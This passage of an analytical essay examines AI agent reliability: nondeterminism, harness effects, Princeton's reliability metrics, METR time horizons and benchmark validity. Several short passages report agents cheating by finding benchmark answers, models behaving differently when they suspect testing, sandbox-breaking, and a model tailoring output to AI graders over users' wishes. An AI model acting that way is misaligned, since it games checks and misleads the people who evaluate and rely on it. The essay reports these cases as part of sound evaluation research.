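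Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and promised to run more sensitive evaluations, including continuous ones on the systems that serve customers.

Many users suspect that companies quietly weaken their models when demand is high. Anthropic denies doing this: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't verify the denial, but neither account contradicts it. The lower effort setting of 2026 applied at all hours, and Anthropic announced it in the product. But Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed, and users whose agents got worse may not care that the model's weights hadn't changed.

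Cost may also have motivated the changes. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic deleted old thinking to save money, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Neither offers direct evidence of the company's motive.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated complaints about its agent, Codex, and found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug in constrained decoding made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. More relevant to long runs, accuracy fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. OpenAI changed the software to stop it from summarising earlier summaries.

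Users had also begun to connect more tools, although their sessions had stayed about the same length. More complicated setups may therefore explain part of the apparent decline.

### How traffic changes an answer

Server traffic can change a model's output even when everything works as intended. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but on most services it doesn't.

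Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

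A model's calculations contain enormous numbers of such sums. To save time, the server's software splits them up differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many others sent a request at that moment, although no text leaks between users.

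Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the team used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the problem still occurs in production.

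Server load can change a model's answers without making them less accurate overall. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes repeated runs of a set of school maths problems under varying server load. Between some pairs of runs, as many as 9.8 per cent of the problems changed between right and wrong, yet overall accuracy stayed between 61.0 and 64.3 per cent, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Long outputs were the most sensitive, and on tasks with short answers no more than 1.5 per cent changed.

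An agent's run is a very long output. If every 1,000 tokens carried a 5 per cent chance that traffic would change one of them, a run of 100,000 tokens would have a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one change. After that, the agent might open a different file, see a different result and form another plan. Bjarnason and colleagues saw their coding agents' runs diverge like this, often within the first few per cent of tokens. Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings, but the study didn't separate traffic from other causes, such as the timing of tools. Traffic clearly makes long runs hard to repeat, but there is no good evidence that it makes them fail more often on average.

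Setting the temperature to zero for consistency may do more harm than the traffic does. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4 per cent of the repairs at its recommended temperature but only 20.4 per cent at zero. In a second harness, its score fell from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent. It solved at least a third fewer repairs at zero, and its overall score still varied just as much from run to run. The larger Devstral-2 showed no significant difference.

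The number format used to run a model can also change its output. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran small models in two common 16-bit formats on the same hardware at temperature zero. The outputs differed for between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts. Two providers serving the same weights in different formats can therefore get different runs, even if both parse tool calls correctly.

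### One model in two harnesses

The largest measured effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with human players, so a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean it solved half the games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's thinking after every action, much as the Claude Code bug did. It kept a record of moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the thinking and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about one-sixth as many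 output tokens.

OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a large effect too when it tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on a set of games that are not public:

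| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Changing the effort setting changed results by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about three in the Provider Adapter harness. More thinking may partly make up for lost history, since an agent that can't remember how a game works has to figure it out again before each move. The bottom row suggests that saved thinking explains only part of the gain. If Astra wrote no thinking at that setting, the gain there must have come mostly from keeping the rest of the history.

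The model mattered at least as much as the harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness, so the newer model scored 55 points higher in the same harness. Changing the harness added another 37 points.

Whether the harness is to blame for the lower score is also debatable. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to use. But Astra could still write notes in that harness, and a person with a notebook could probably solve the games. ARC Prize thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to solve them under those conditions. By that standard, a model that needs its developer's software to do well is somewhat brittle.

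The games also have fixed rules and clear goals. A good memory may help less when an agent has to interpret a shop's vague policy on expired coupons.

### Failures that remain in controlled tests

If the product were the whole problem, agents would stop failing once researchers held it fixed. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, such as ordering a test or requesting a medicine. Each model attempted every task five times with the same prompt, records and harness. The researchers ran the models on their own machines, where output at temperature zero was exactly repeatable, so changing traffic wasn't a factor. They then compared the orders that the agents placed at two higher temperatures:

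| Model and temperature | Tasks where orders differed, out of those with any order | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 3 of 20 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 10 of 20 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 11 of 21 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 of 43 | 18% |

Llama's orders differed in clinical content, such as the dose, on 28 tasks at the higher temperature, while neither model's orders differed in this way at the lower one. Temperature therefore explains much of the inconsistency, as supporters of the product view would expect. But it explains little of the failure, since Qwen3-4B still failed 69 per cent of its attempts at the lower temperature, even though it placed nearly the same orders every time.

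A better harness might have prevented some of these failures. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a revised version with examples, memory and simpler tools, in which GPT-4.1 succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Since GPT-4.1 is also a much stronger model, the result doesn't show how much the harness contributed.

Results from models this small are weak evidence about leading agents, but larger models also fail when the setup is fixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that leading models behaved inconsistently under controlled conditions. Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors made models less accurate at keeping a running sum, although nothing else in the setup changed.

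A developer can test whether the product caused a particular failure by restoring the full history and replaying the session from just before the mistake. This takes several replays, because the outcome can vary by chance. If the agent fails nine times out of ten in the original product but only once in ten with its deleted thinking restored, the deletion is very probably the cause. If it still fails nine times out of ten, the developer should look for another cause.

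## Whether reliability rises with capability

The failures that remain in a fixed setup might disappear as models improve. If so, a shop whose refund agent fails one time in ten could wait for a later model. People who expect this to happen note that models keep completing longer tasks, and that an agent that never failed would be perfectly reliable by definition. Others think reliability is a separate property that lags behind capability and needs its own work. They think a better model may complete more refunds and still give no sign of which ones it will get wrong.

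### Longer tasks at the same success rate

The best evidence that reliability will rise with capability comes from METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and derives both its 50% and 80% horizons from a single curve.

The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, up from a previous best of 20, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which cites METR's report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview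 at four hours in early 2026. METR changed its set of tasks between the last two measurements, so the comparison is approximate.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could still shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A small improvement can therefore carry an agent's horizon through that range, so some of the early growth in 80% horizons may have required little improvement. The growth from 25 minutes to four hours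 is almost entirely above that range, where difficulty rises again with task length.

For a task of fixed length, a longer horizon means fewer failures. Suppose the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, roughly as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A curve of the kind METR fits then gives:

| 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 94% |
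| 64 hours | 98.5% |

Once success is high, each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate. If the horizon doubled every four months, agents' success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 50 to 98.5 per cent in two years. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing all of 100 tasks, and if two of the 100 were broken, a perfect agent would score 98.

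Performance on the longest tasks is also becoming difficult to measure. In January, METR (2026) noted that its suite contained relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models, and it now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) also explains that the value for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how the testers treat cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round of METR's tests in November. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

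There is also some evidence from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress at a fixed task length, but OpenAI was measuring its own products, and the agents still failed more than half the time. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon for such work is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google.

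### What a horizon leaves out

A model's time horizon doesn't show how its failures are spread across tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone could rely on GPT-5 for the first third if they knew which tasks those were, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

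Nor does it show whether the agent notices its failures, or how much damage they do. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, designed their study to measure these things separately from average success. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measure | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
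| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way |
| | Mix of actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | How few edits turn one attempt's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and tool use vary between attempts |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
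| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to tools and data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
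| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that completes 80 of 100 refunds correctly and reports 80 per cent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for every refund, so nobody can use it to find the 20 mistakes. Its discrimination score is therefore 0.5, no better than chance.

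The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest is GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 were left out because they have known errors. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under identical conditions. They ran the tasks again with five rewordings of each instruction, with tool faults injected at a probability of 20 per cent, and with renamed or reformatted tools. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, and the researchers used a language model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

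The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 per cent would still get a good average.

### The consistency score and its correction

If an agent succeeds at a task with observed frequency p, its outcome consistency on that task is

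(2p − 1)².

A success rate of 0.9 gives a score of 0.8², or 0.64. A rate of 0.1 gives (−0.8)², which is also 0.64, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0. An agent that reliably fails therefore gets the same score as one that reliably succeeds. The score is designed to measure only whether the agent behaves the same way each time, and the accuracy figure measures its ability.

An earlier version of the study got this wrong, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results. The old score was 1 minus the ratio of the variance in a task's results to the largest variance possible at that success rate. The researchers calculated the first variance with a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K attempts. With five attempts, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task that had both successes and failures. This made the score −0.25, which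 the software replaced with zero.

| Successes in five attempts | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The old measure was the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed. Four readers independently spotted the problem. The new score describes the observed attempts rather than estimating the underlying success rate, so it slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. On a task with a 50% chance of success, five attempts will sometimes agree by luck, and the expected score is 0.2 instead of 0.

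The corrected formula also has a close link to pass^k. If you expand the square and average over tasks, you get

consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2),

apart from the small-sample effect. An agent with a pass@1 of 80 per cent and a pass^2 of 70 per cent has a consistency of 0.6. If the two pass rates are equal, it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, and its consistency is 1.

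### What changed in two years

Rabanser and colleagues report that over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to fail. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their use of tokens and computing power also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

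Some measures did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules (the most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund), and their confidence matched their success rates more closely. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

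Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although all the new models were noticeably more accurate. Of the results here, this one counts most against waiting for newer models to become reliable.

The study has limits that make a trend harder to measure. It used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, so a single task is worth almost four percentage points and small changes may be noise. Each benchmark used one harness, and another could give different results. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove sampling randomness, but reasoning models, which include most of the newest models, don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults. The extra randomness could hide some of the newest models' progress. The effect may be small, since the coding agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests varied as much at temperature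 zero as at the usual settings.

### How far the score follows accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. If so, it would be unsurprising for reliability to rise only a little while accuracy rises a lot. Robustness is the clearest case, because it is the ratio of accuracy on reworded instructions to accuracy on the originals. An agent that succeeds on 40 per cent of tasks with the original instructions and 36 per cent with reworded ones scores 0.9. If those rates later rise to 80 and 72 per cent, it still scores 0.9, even though it now fails 28 in 100 reworded requests instead of 64.

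The published scores show that reliability isn't really independent of accuracy. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's table, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92. Grouping the agents by accuracy and averaging their scores gives:

| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three least accurate | 24% | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
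| Eight in the middle | 55% | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Four most accurate | 78% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

As agents become more capable, their outcome consistency falls and then rises, which is what the formula implies. A weak agent fails at most tasks every time, which counts as consistent. As it improves, it occasionally succeeds at some of them, so it becomes less consistent. It becomes consistent again when it succeeds nearly every time. A model that moved from the first group to the second would complete more than twice as many tasks but score slightly lower for consistency. This may also help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task, and both explanations could be true.

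About four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the bottom and top groups comes from predictability, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the top agents know more about their own mistakes. The least accurate agents succeeded 24 per cent of the time, and their confidence was off by 55 percentage points on average, as it would be if they claimed to be about 80 per cent sure of everything. An agent that kept claiming 80 per cent confidence would become almost perfectly calibrated just by reaching 80 per cent accuracy.

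Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and the top group does no better on it than the middle group. The most accurate agent in the table, at 80.0 per cent, scored 0.54. Its confidence would be higher for a random success than for a random failure only slightly more often than chance.

The overall reliability score does rise with accuracy, so people who expect capability to help are right about more than the Princeton headline suggests. But accuracy alone doesn't determine the score. One agent with 50.3 per cent accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.80, while another with 52.8 per cent has 0.73.

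The formula also implies that very high accuracy guarantees high consistency. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be reliable, but call the argument "practically vacuous" because today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

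### pass^k and a moving target

Stronger models can score lower than older ones when the test is harder. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench in 2024, while newer, stronger models complete only around 25 per cent of tasks in τ-Knowledge, a benchmark from the same family that simulates a bank.

A high average pass rate also doesn't show how consistent agents have become. With the 82.2 per cent pass rate in τ^τ-Bench, pass^8 could be as low as 21 per cent, if every task has the same chance of success, or as high as 82 per cent, if the same tasks always succeed and the rest always fail. For GPT-4o, the range was 2 to 61 per cent. The higher average raises both ends of the range but still leaves it wide.

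### Rarer failures and failures you can see coming

If an agent used to get 30 refunds in 100 wrong and now gets 5 wrong, 25 more customers in every 100 receive the right amount of money. They benefit even if every reliability score, whether a ratio or a normalised variance, stays the same. This is the best reason not to read the Princeton results as a lack of progress.

How the shop can handle the remaining failures depends on whether it can predict where they will occur. Suppose it handles 1,000 refunds a month and the agent gets 100 of them wrong. If all 100 involve gift cards, the shop can send gift-card refunds to its staff and let the agent do the rest. If the failures are scattered at random, staff have to check all 1,000 refunds to catch them. If the agent's success rate rises to 99 per cent and the failures are still scattered, there are ten a month, and staff must check about 100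 refunds to find each one. They will probably stop checking, and the ten mistakes will reach customers.

An agent that could accurately flag its likely errors would solve this problem, because staff would need to check only the refunds it flagged. But with a discrimination score near 0.54, its warnings would be almost useless. Discrimination is therefore the most important measure for unattended work, and also one where progress is least clear.

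The severity of mistakes also matters. A shop may accept one wrong $20 refund in 1,000, but not one deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant, since a person reviews its work, and still be unacceptable when working on its own. This is why coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability. The case for waiting is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm or a person will check the result.

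### A test that could settle it

Testing each new model on the same easy tasks would be more useful for settling this question than writing harder ones. Researchers could write several hundred short, unusual tasks that today's best agents nearly always complete, keep them private, and run each new model on them in the same harness. If reliability rises with capability, the failure rate should keep halving each time the length of task that models can complete doubles, perhaps from 4 per cent to 2 and then 1. If reliability is a separate property, the failure rate should level off even as the same models complete longer tasks.

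For us to be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time, it must complete 299 attempts without a failure. Each attempt should be at a different task.

A second experiment would separate reliability from accuracy by giving each model tasks at its own 80% horizon, which is about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. All the models would then succeed about 80% of the time, so any difference in consistency or discrimination could not come from accuracy. If the newer models scored higher on those measures, reliability would be rising with capability. If the scores stayed flat, a better model would still get the shop's refunds right more often, but the shop would be no better at guessing which ones had gone wrong.

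METR runs every task six times and publishes its raw data, so anyone could already compare consistency across several years of models at matched success rates. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on another third, which implies a consistency of at least 0.67. Measuring discrimination would require new runs in which the agents also state how confident they are.

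## Whether benchmark scores predict deployed performance

Benchmarks are only useful for comparing the reliability of models if they measure what they are supposed to. A shop that picks its refund agent from a leaderboard will probably choose well if the benchmark's tasks, tools and rules for success are close to the shop's own. But a benchmark can rank models in the right order and still greatly overstate how much work they can do.

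Scores can mislead for at least six reasons, and each can push a score up or down:

| Cause | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Most tasks are short and common | Testers drop tasks that models have mastered |
| Simulated users | They supply every detail the agent needs | They supply a wrong detail |
| Leaked answers | The agent looks up the solution | Testers fail a run for cheating when the agent could have succeeded honestly |
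| Faulty graders | They accept poor work | They reject correct work |
| Harness | Developers tuned it to the test | It lacks a tool that the real product has |
| Narrow success criteria | They ignore faults that users would mind | They demand details that users don't need |

### Complete briefs and whole projects

In late 2025, two tests of professional work gave very different impressions of AI models' abilities. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a person's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people in nearly all sectors. Models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on entire freelance projects, and the best agent completed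 only 2.5 per cent of them.

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects, including animated adverts, product designs and floor plans. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the client's files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

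By mid-2026 the best rate had risen from 4.2 per cent, for Opus 4.6, to 15.8 per cent, for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newer figure, along with 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement probably came from the newer test setup, in which agents could operate graphical programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and revised their work after a second agent criticised it. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 shared this setup, so the gap between them is better evidence that the model itself improved.

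Agents were about as likely to complete projects that had taken people many hours as shorter ones, so a time horizon measured on software tasks would poorly predict their success on this kind of work. They also could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

The Remote Labor Index covers only part of a freelancer's job, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to a client and those whose results take time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index, GDPval and a third benchmark. They expect agents to become more useful as scores on all three rise, but argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean agents could take over whole jobs.

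In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. A real customer with two recent orders might write "I want to return my order" without saying which one, and Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess when such details are missing. If the simulated customers give their order numbers more readily than real ones do, the benchmark will fail to detect agents that guess.

A tuned harness can also make a general-purpose model look better than it will be in another product. Albayaydh and colleagues report that success on WebArena, a test of web browsing, rose from about 14 to 61.7 per cent in roughly eighteen months. But the later score came from a specialised business harness, which a company that rents only the model doesn't get.

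### Leaked answers and broken tests

Princeton researchers checked the harness they had used for GAIA and found three ways an agent could reach the answers. The correct answer was in a file in a folder the agent could open. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, which an agent could use as a search term. And because many GAIA questions require web browsing, an agent could visit a site that hosted the answers. The researchers found many cases of agents going straight to such a site. They have since removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

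The same check found faults that made agents fail unfairly. A missing software component made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. They could import some Python packages but not many of those packages' modules, and they had a special function for reading files but none for writing them. The spreadsheet fault would have lowered accuracy but raised consistency, because Princeton's formula gives the full consistency score of 1 to any task an agent always fails.

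Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair tasks, could also be too high or too low. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI found broken tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, too.

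Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats. METR's June 2026 time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and may understate the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting them as successes raises the estimate, but users won't see that performance on tasks that have no such shortcut. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, so the measurement is little help in deciding how long a task one could safely give the model.

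A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Graders that are too generous

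Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for earlier models matched that of human evaluators. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
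| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A company that used the judge to choose a model might choose well, but would expect two or three times as much acceptable work as the model produced.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why AI agents may be unreliable judges of 3D design work. A client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are still weak at using such programs.

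Later models may have become better at pleasing automated judges. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will value, even when the user wanted something else. He says user feedback was mostly negative despite the model's strong scores. This is one commentator's impression, and people who dislike a model may be more likely to post about it. Still, his account fits the Center for AI Safety's measurements.

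Automatic tests can also overstate the quality of AI-written code. METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The tests check whether a program behaves correctly, but maintainers also have to read the code and keep it working for years.

A model can earn substantial partial credit while finishing few tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and graded them by the standards Epoch uses for employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. The chance of missing at least one requirement rises with the number of requirements, just as the chance of making an error rises with the number of steps. A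 model with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

Epoch's score is slightly too low in one respect. The researchers dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score can stay low while agents do more of the work.

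### Changing leaderboards

Leaderboards that combine many benchmarks depend on which ones they include. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, revised its index twice within about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the scores:

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

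Fable's five-point lead disappeared when Artificial Analysis removed a test that had become too easy and added others. The company also raised the share of hidden tests from 20 to 45 per cent to make it harder for models to score well by memorising answers. A shop that wants a model to handle refunds would learn more from the individual results. Astra did better at automating workflows, which is closer to handling refunds than scientific computing, where Fable did better.

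Two scores on the same benchmark may not cover the same tasks either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Those nine make up 7 per cent of the test, so excluding them could affect much of the gap.

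### Two research papers

Better graders and cleaner data can't show how an agent handles work that has no fixed measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed too much for its predictions to be trusted. An agent received each paper's central question, and the paper's authors reviewed the result. Because the papers weren't public yet, the agent couldn't look up the answers.

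The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. A benchmark of engineering tasks would have accurately predicted how the agents did on that part of the work, but greatly overestimated their ability to produce a good paper.

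The agents' main problem was poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned promising ideas after small, inconclusive tests. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. They also spent less than half of their budget for model use, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit despite explicit instructions about length.

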